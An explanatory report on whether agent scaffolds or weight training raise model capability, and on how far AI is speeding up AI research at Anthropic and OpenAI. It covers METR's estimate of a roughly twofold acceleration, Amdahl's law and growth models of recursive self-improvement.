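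The choice of model mattered much more than revision. Sonnet solved 85% to 89% of the tasks and Haiku 44% to 49%, where a task counted as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. The type of feedback made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of code changed fell over the session. On average, each commit changed about 77% as much code as the one before. The figure was a similar 86% in 9,395 sessions from before the company's programmers used AI tools. People tend to make large changes first and polish afterwards, so this pattern is not evidence of a limit specific to AI models. A one-line fix can also matter more than a thousand new lines, so the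 amount of code changed is a poor measure of quality.

The same paper proves that picking the best of several agents' answers reaches the highest ceiling among those agents but cannot exceed it. This limit holds for any single task, but across a whole benchmark a group can outscore its best agent. If one agent solves only the odd-numbered tasks and another only the even-numbered ones, picking the right answer each time solves them all.

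Picking the right answer requires a verifier that can recognise it. Without one, the agents can vote, but a majority vote fails on any task that at least half of them get wrong. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues treated the 30 combinations of model, feedback and run as separate agents and found that, on 23 of the 55 tasks, at least half of them were wrong. There was at least one task that all 30 got wrong. All the agents used models from one company, so a more varied group might do better.

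### More reliable, or able to solve more?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment comparing four versions of an agent built on the same model. The first version would have no tools, the second could run tests, the third could also search the code, and the fourth could also write tools that it keeps for later rounds. Every version would attempt the same tasks many times, and the researchers would count the tasks each version solved at least once. If that number stayed the same across versions, the better scaffolds would not have enlarged the set of solutions the model can reach.

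The count matters because a scaffold can raise an agent's average score in two ways. It can make the agent more reliable on tasks that it already solves occasionally, or it can let the agent solve tasks that it never solved before. Researchers separate these with a measure called pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. If the agent solves a task c times in n attempts, the estimate for that task is

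pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A task that the agent solves once in 64 tries adds only 1/64 of a task to pass@1 but a whole task to pass@64.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, came close to running the proposed experiment. They used Meta-Harness to rewrite the scaffolds of several models, and then measured pass@k before and after. The models had to identify criminal charges from Chinese case descriptions (LawBench), name the ingredients of chemical reactions (USPTO) and diagnose illnesses from symptoms (Symptom2Disease):

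| Benchmark and model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench, GPT-OSS-20B | 18.9% | 44.0% | 53% | 56% |
| LawBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.0% | 38.7% | 60% | 59% |
| USPTO, GPT-OSS-20B | 6.3% | 9.6% | 28% | 32% |
| Symptom2Disease, GPT-OSS-20B | 82.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 94.8% |

On LawBench, the new scaffold more than doubled the smaller model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) but barely changed the number of tasks the model solved at least once. The model gained seven tasks and lost four, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of 100 tasks. About 21 of the 25 points of improvement in pass@1 came from tasks the model had already solved at least once with the old scaffold.

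Scaffolds helped more when the agent could search for information. In HotpotQA, a question may require facts from two Wikipedia articles. One question was about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used its second search to repeat the question, and it failed to find the article on Litto in all 128 attempts. With the same model, the new scaffold used its second search to look up what the first had identified. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

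Such cases were uncommon among the hardest HotpotQA questions. With 128 attempts per question, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% with the original scaffold and at most 73.2% with the rewritten ones. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78.0% with the original scaffold. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search with more emphasis on hard questions, a larger share of Qwen3-8B's attempts succeeded, but it still solved only 73.2% of the questions within 128 attempts. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, rewritten scaffolds raised the share of hard tasks solved by GPT-OSS-120B from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. The model also reached 92.1% with the original scaffold when it did more reasoning.

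These results support the assumption that scaffolds can help a model solve tasks it couldn't solve before, but suggest that most of the gain often comes from solving tasks more reliably when the model could already solve them some of the time. They don't establish how much the best possible scaffold would help. Kim and colleagues chose scaffolds by their validation scores, not by how many new tasks they could solve, so a different search might have found scaffolds that solved more new tasks. Also, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the new scaffolds, and the smaller models might not have been able to write equally good ones for themselves.

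### Scaffolds and stronger models

If weights limit what a scaffold can do, replacing the model should usually matter more than replacing the scaffold. Recent comparisons mostly fit this. On *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark discussed in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models with the same scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models each attempted 642 programming tasks with three scaffolds. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in success and the choice of scaffold 0.3%, while differences between the tasks explained 32%. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

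Adding features to a scaffold can make a model perform worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three full-featured scaffolds with the minimal mini-swe-agent, using four models. None of the three improved any model's single-attempt success rate, and one lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's by 29.3 points.

These comparisons cover only existing scaffolds, so they cannot rule out a much better one. Comparing overall scores can also miss some of a scaffold's effects. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a different scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves while its total score stays about the same.

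Weaker models seem to depend more on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark. Weaker models may therefore gain more from a better scaffold, but they may also be worse at designing one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Hui Xue and Fan Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process. The self-designed process worked better than standard procedures with a strong model and worse with a medium one.

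### SIA: changing the scaffold, then the weights

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change both the scaffold and the weights. The task model is gpt-oss-120b. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes its first scaffold, reads the logs after each run, and decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the model. The training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In all three experiments, Claude began with scaffold changes and switched to training when progress stalled.

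| Task | First scaffold | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weight changes | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| GPU kernel, runtime | about 14,300 µs | 12,483 µs | 1,017 µs | 1,161 µs |
| RNA denoising, score out of 1 | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

For LawBench, the agent wrote programs that sorted legal cases by criminal charge. The scaffold changes led to a conventional text classifier, which counts short sequences of characters and learns from labelled cases which sequences go with each charge. Claude adjusted its settings until accuracy levelled off at 50.0%. Reinforcement learning then rewarded gpt-oss-120b for writing programs that classified more cases correctly, and accuracy rose to 70.1%.

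The GPU kernel is a small program for a calculation used to predict protein structures. Most of the model's attempts failed to compile or ran slowly, so the training gave much more weight to the few that ran fast. Each attempt's weight was proportional to e^(r/β), where r is its reward and a smaller β favors the best attempts more strongly. The final kernel was about 12 times as fast as the best one from scaffold changes alone.

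In the RNA task, the agent had to fill in gaps in measurements of gene activity in single cells. Scaffold changes improved the settings of an existing method until the score stalled at 0.241. After the first round of training, the model added steps that set negative estimates to zero and rounded the rest to whole numbers, since a cell cannot contain a negative or fractional number of molecules. The score rose to 0.289.

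### Does a stall prove a ceiling?

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that weight updates build "domain intuition that no prompt or scaffold can instil". Their results show that training helped after one scaffold search, with one budget, had stopped finding improvements. A different search or a larger budget might have found more.

In the RNA result, for example, the missing improvement was two lines of code that any competent programmer could add to a scaffold. The search had not tried it, but nothing about the original weights prevented it from working.

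The LawBench result has a similar problem. Training produced a program that classified 70.1% of the test cases correctly. A developer could give that program to the original model as a tool, and the agent would get the same score with its weights unchanged. So the original model could score above 50.0% with a better scaffold, and 50.0% was at most the best result this system could find before training. The same goes for the GPU kernel, which a developer could also save and reuse.

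This makes the ceiling harder to define. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any short program, so with unlimited attempts and a reliable verifier it would eventually write the better classifier without further training. In practice, the ceiling has to mean the best result within a given amount of time and computing power. Training can still be extremely valuable because it makes the model much more likely to write good programs, so finding one takes far fewer attempts.

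SIA does not show that training was the better use of the budget, because Hebbar and colleagues report neither a run that spent the same computing power on more scaffold changes nor a run that changed only the weights. The weights-only run would show how much the earlier scaffold work contributed.

The point where scaffold improvements stall may also vary between experiments. *SIA-W*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same system and tasks as the longer paper, reports that weight updates added 16 points on LawBench rather than 20 and cut the GPU kernel's runtime by 19% rather than 92%. If the final kernel was equally fast in both, scaffold changes had already brought the runtime down to about 1,260 µs in the abstract, but only to 12,483 µs in the longer paper. That tenfold difference would be strong evidence that the slower result was not the limit of what scaffold changes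 could achieve.

SIA also doesn't show how far gpt-oss-120b could have improved its own scaffold, because Claude improved it instead. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system in which the same model edits the scaffold and solves the tasks, with no outside model. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta-Harness on Meta-Harness's text-classification tasks. But this system also changes the model's weights, so it doesn't show how far scaffold changes alone can go.

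### Rewards from the test set

The LawBench score has another weakness. Hebbar and colleagues say they evaluated the agent on 913 held-out test cases, but also that during training the system ran each program "against the test split" to calculate its reward. If so, the model learned from its results on the same cases that produced the final score, and 70.1% probably overstates how well it would do on new ones.

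Picking the luckiest program would explain only part of the 20-point gain. If someone tested 1,000 equally good programs on 913 cases and kept the best, chance would raise its score by roughly five percentage points, or less if the programs made similar mistakes. Reinforcement learning can inflate the score further with each update, because the model then writes more programs like those that did well on these particular cases. The 50.0% from scaffold changes may also be too high, because Claude read detailed logs from the evaluation data before each rewrite. Without a test on new cases, it is impossible to say how much of the gap between the two scores is real.

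The comparison with the previous best score, 45.0%, is also uneven. That score matches the result in *Meta-Harness* (2026), which used the same model with fixed weights. According to Kim and colleagues, the LawBench data distributed with Meta-Harness contain 200 labelled examples, 50 validation cases and 100 test cases. SIA had 5,332 labelled examples, which could give a text classifier a large advantage.

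This problem matters less for the GPU kernel, because the goal was a fast program for a fixed calculation. A kernel that runs in 1,017 µs is useful even if the method works nowhere else. The RNA result falls in between. Rounding to whole numbers should help with other cell data, but settings tuned on one set of pancreas cells may not.

Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge a related risk. Because the scaffold and the weights adapt to the same verifier and to each other, the combined system may score well but fail when either part changes. *HarnessCompass* (2026) used a simple check for overfitting. It improved a scaffold using 50 SWE-bench tasks, then tested it on 450 unseen ones. SIA could do the same by calculating all its rewards on part of the 5,332 training cases and using the 913 test cases only once, at the end.

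## How AI systems automate AI research, and how much it speeds progress

In the SIA experiments, Claude rewrote the scaffold of a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained that model. Claude itself did not change. AI companies now use their models in much the same way, on a far larger scale, to help build successor models.

A company can use its best current model to help develop the next one. The model writes training code, runs small experiments and finds a better mixture of data, while its own weights stay fixed. Engineers use the resulting programs, datasets, settings and reports in a training run, which produces a new set of weights. The old model starts its next task with the same abilities as before, apart from any notes or tools in its scaffold. The company benefits only once its staff switch to the new model, so improvement comes in steps, each requiring a training run.

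### The research cycle, stage by stage

Research at an AI company is a cycle of choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, reading the results and deciding what to use in the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how much of this work Claude had taken over by spring 2026.

People still chose most of the questions. Anthropic found that Claude could work out its own method for a vague problem but was much worse than people at deciding which goals were worth pursuing. The company considers "research taste" a human advantage for now, by which it means judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Staff who worked with the models came up with far more ideas than the company could pursue, which presumably made choosing among them a bigger part of the job.

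Claude had gone further in designing experiments. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The measure was the share of the gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

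For example, if the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that scores 70% recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments, shared their findings and recovered 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Problems with a clear numerical score suit agents unusually well, just as programming tests suit self-improving scaffolds.

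AI had taken over writing code more completely than any other stage of AI research. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks, up from 26% six months earlier, although another copy of Claude judged the results. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by the following spring. Engineers had moved to directing and reviewing, and Claude did some of the reviewing. Anthropic estimated that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

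Running experiments and training models involves a lot of troubleshooting. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would normally have expected this to take two or three days. Anthropic also gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these figures do not mean that real training runs became 52 times faster.

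METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded that as of October 2026, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important training work on its own (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). But Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

Anthropic has compared models with researchers at reading results and deciding what to try next. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. The models had an advantage in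 these cases because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The test shows that newer models make better suggestions than older ones, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

Anthropic describes no case in which Claude decided what would go into a new model. That decision depends heavily on knowing which results to trust. The agents' method for supervising a stronger model scored 97% in a small test but did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so a company that chose methods by test scores alone could easily pick bad ones.

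### Why lines of code do not measure research speed

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The figure was in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only merged code. The 80% figure also leaves out some code Claude wrote, because the company cannot always tell who wrote each line.

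These percentages don't measure how much AI speeds up the work. If an engineer who writes 100 lines of code a day by hand starts using an agent that adds 900 lines of routine tests a day, AI writes 90% of the code, but the engineer may be getting little more done. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues more generally that nobody knows how to convert the share of code written by AI into a speedup for engineers.

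Output per person is somewhat more informative. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code also did work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Such fixes help customers but may not help build the next model.

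Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure is still useful. If the new lines of code are as good and as concise as the old ones, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Other METR staff disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI speeds up their work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this answer would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI systems and having staff who got four hours of work done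 in every hour, meetings and thinking included. Redwood thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its small sample and coarse answer options. By October, staff were putting their own speedup at about 12 times on average, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), but this figure came from emoji reactions to informal polls.

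Even an accurate answer would describe people's work, not the models' progress. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for computing power to run them, and all ten may fail.

### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast the models themselves were improving. METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing roughly fifteen employees, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

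Measuring the pace over several years is difficult because individual benchmarks wear out. A test that was hard in 2024 may be trivial by 2026, and a test that is hard in 2026 would have given every 2024 model a score near zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

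expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The index uses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI, which includes models it has not released.

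To calculate an acceleration factor, METR plotted each model's score against time and compared the slopes of two trend lines:

acceleration factor = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

For unreleased models, METR used the date on which most Anthropic employees could start using them. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader's reanalysis, estimates the later trend at 29 points a year. METR's main estimate is that the later trend is 1.9 times as fast as the earlier one, so the earlier trend must have been about 15 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed almost two years to make the progress it made in one.

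| METR's estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. That assumption matters because a ratio of slopes makes sense only if a point means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the main analysis assumes, recent models have made less progress than their scores suggest. Changing the assumption gave factors from 1.1, which would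 be barely noticeable, to 2.9. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration in the main estimate is measurement error.

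Including unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The unreleased models made that explanation less plausible, but they did not rule out a jump combined with faster progress. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, the lines also matched the data quite well. The difference matters for forecasting because a jump raises model capabilities once, while a steeper slope keeps raising them.

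Part of the apparent acceleration may also be a return to normal, if Anthropic went through an unusually slow period before late 2025.

METR's headline figure of about 2 is therefore a judgement, not the output of a formula. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it. They also drew on non-public measures of training, so a reader with only the index should probably be less confident than METR. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well it applies to more complex work. Suitable tests are also running out. The full title of another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

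### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI assistance, such as buying computing power faster, hiring more people or finding a better training method. METR considered these explanations and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

METR reached this figure partly by elimination, as it was confident that the company's training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the change. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of it by October 2026. In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff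 had no consensus on AI's share. METR called its figure subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind it.

If Anthropic's old pace was 1, its current pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the difference, then its pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not believe that AI had made its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). METR's factor of 2 compares Anthropic with its own past, so the two statements could both be true. They were close in any case, since METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

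A rival explanation for the speedup is reinforcement learning. In late 2024, OpenAI began releasing reasoning models, trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability sped up around that time, though mainly in areas such as programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. In the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration, nostalgebraist reasons, the industry's most advanced models should now be improving four times as fast as they originally did. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Anthropic's acceleration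 might then have come from the same kind of reasoning training, a year later.

This fits the timing of the change at Anthropic well, and METR agrees that factors other than AI were important at the start. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace up since. A new training method should increase a company's speed once, after which the trend runs straight again, whereas AI assistance should keep making the trend steeper as the assistants improve. One year of data, with a possible jump in the middle, is too little to distinguish these explanations, so the case for 80% depends largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

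Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has greatly increased the amount of research work Anthropic can do, but thinks some of the acceleration came from progress being easier than before, as with reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist released its record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

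loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on through N tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability for the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

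In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The loss leaves out improvements made after pretraining, so OpenAI's models are not necessarily improving seven times as fast overall. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI was making rapid progress by other means during the years when the loss hardly moved.

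The slow early trend also inflates the ratio. At 0.022 a year, it adds up to a drop of about 0.09 over four years, and the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Nearly all the improvement in the early trend could therefore have come from that one step. Any return to steady progress would look like a large acceleration compared with a period of near stagnation.

Still, the record rules out one explanation that Anthropic's index cannot. Reasoning training happens after pretraining, so a late arrival of reinforcement learning cannot explain why OpenAI's pretraining improved in 2026. The cause could have been AI assistance, more computing power, better data or a discovery by OpenAI's researchers, and the loss figures cannot separate these. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which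 suggests he thought the largest contributions from AI were still to come.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The calculation uses effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms in one number. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as the extra computing power that would have produced the same gain with the old algorithms. If a company doubles its training compute and finds algorithms twice as efficient, its effective compute quadruples.

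Researchers mainly improve the algorithms. Since computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Let s be the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms. To double the overall pace, algorithms must improve

1 + 1/s

times as fast as before. If they normally account for half of progress, they must improve three times as fast. If they account for two thirds, the figure is 2.5, and these two values match the range that Cotra considers reasonable.

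Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal importance, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(research work × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much research work. Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold increase, allowing for some uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more work. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary increase is about tenfold. This is more like giving each researcher ten working days per calendar day than giving each a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done.

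Cotra notes that tenfold is surprisingly close to the twelvefold speedup in Anthropic's staff polls. The match is weak evidence, because the calculation squares the speedup factor and so magnifies any error in it. If algorithms normally account for half of progress and AI caused all of the acceleration, an overall factor of 1.3 requires only about 2.6 times as much research work, while a factor of 3 requires 25 times as much. METR would not have been surprised by either factor, so the calculation would have fit almost any answer from the staff. A safer conclusion is that even a modest acceleration in model progress implies a substantially larger one in the work of the people who build the models.

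### Forecasts that were too low

Few outside researchers expected an acceleration this large so soon. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. The range that METR now considers plausible starts at 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. Dividing out the part of the acceleration that METR does not attribute to AI leaves a factor of about 1.7, still well above Greenblatt's forecast.

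Mowshowitz also puts METR's result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within a few years. Many readers considered the scenario extreme when it appeared. Cotra agrees that a naive extrapolation suggests much faster progress than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*.

Some of this was predictable, because Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. Mowshowitz argues that people who found the report surprising had not taken the companies' own statements seriously enough. Some caution was reasonable, though, because those statements relied heavily on staff surveys and counts of code, and the companies had an interest in impressive numbers. METR's outside assessment was therefore worth more than another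 company announcement, even though most of its evidence was missing.

Davidson now thinks that full automation of AI research is considerably closer, because AI is better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster. He has changed his mind less about what would happen after full automation. A doubling of the pace of progress shows that extra research work can still speed it up at today's level of automation, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could start to matter later.

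## What limits the speed-up from automated research

AI speeds up some parts of research far more than others. An agent may write code in minutes that used to take a researcher days, but the training run that tests the code can take as long as before. The slow parts then take up most of the total time, so speeding up the other parts further saves little.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967, in an argument about computers with many processors. If a share f of the work runs s times faster, the speed-up for the whole job is

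speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes ten days, eight for programming and analysis and two for a training run. If AI does the programming and analysis ten times as fast, that work takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 2.8, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if AI did that work instantly, the two-day training run would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 5.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
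|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, extending that help to 95% of the work nearly doubles the overall speed-up. Making the help on the original 80% another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up by only a third. The last few tasks that AI cannot do therefore have a large effect on the total. The formula also suggests how Anthropic's staff could report a twelvefold speed-up in their own work while METR estimates that the company's models improve only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up half of a job twelvefold, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast.

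Amdahl's law assumes a fixed set of tasks, but researchers can change how they work. When code is quick to write and training runs are slow, they can check the code more carefully so that fewer runs fail, or try an idea on many small models before training a large one. The law also describes a one-time gain, so it doesn't address whether faster research produces AI systems that are better at research and speed it up again.

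### The returns parameter

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually rest on a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant, the model is

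growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. With the same effort, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In the simplest case, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

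growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ − β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a single returns parameter:

r = λ / β

Each doubling of research effort eventually brings r doublings of efficiency. If r is above 1, progress speeds up, because each round of improvement adds more research effort than the next round needs. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows. In this model, even full automation doesn't cause an intelligence explosion if ideas become harder to find too quickly, although I. J. Good thought that machines designing better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

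For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before. At that rate, it takes ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, for the pace to double. But if the first doubling takes three months and r never changes, efficiency becomes infinite in less than four years, because the ever-shorter doubling times add up to a finite total. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last.

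A growth model that reaches infinity must stop applying at some point, because nothing real becomes infinite. *From AGI to ASI* notes that frictions in natural systems usually bend such curves into an S shape long before then, and that nobody knows at what point this would happen for automated AI research.

### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports two sets of estimates of r. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI run from 0.8 to 3.5. Both ranges include values below and above 1, and Forethought gives roughly even odds that a loop of AI improving AI software would accelerate.

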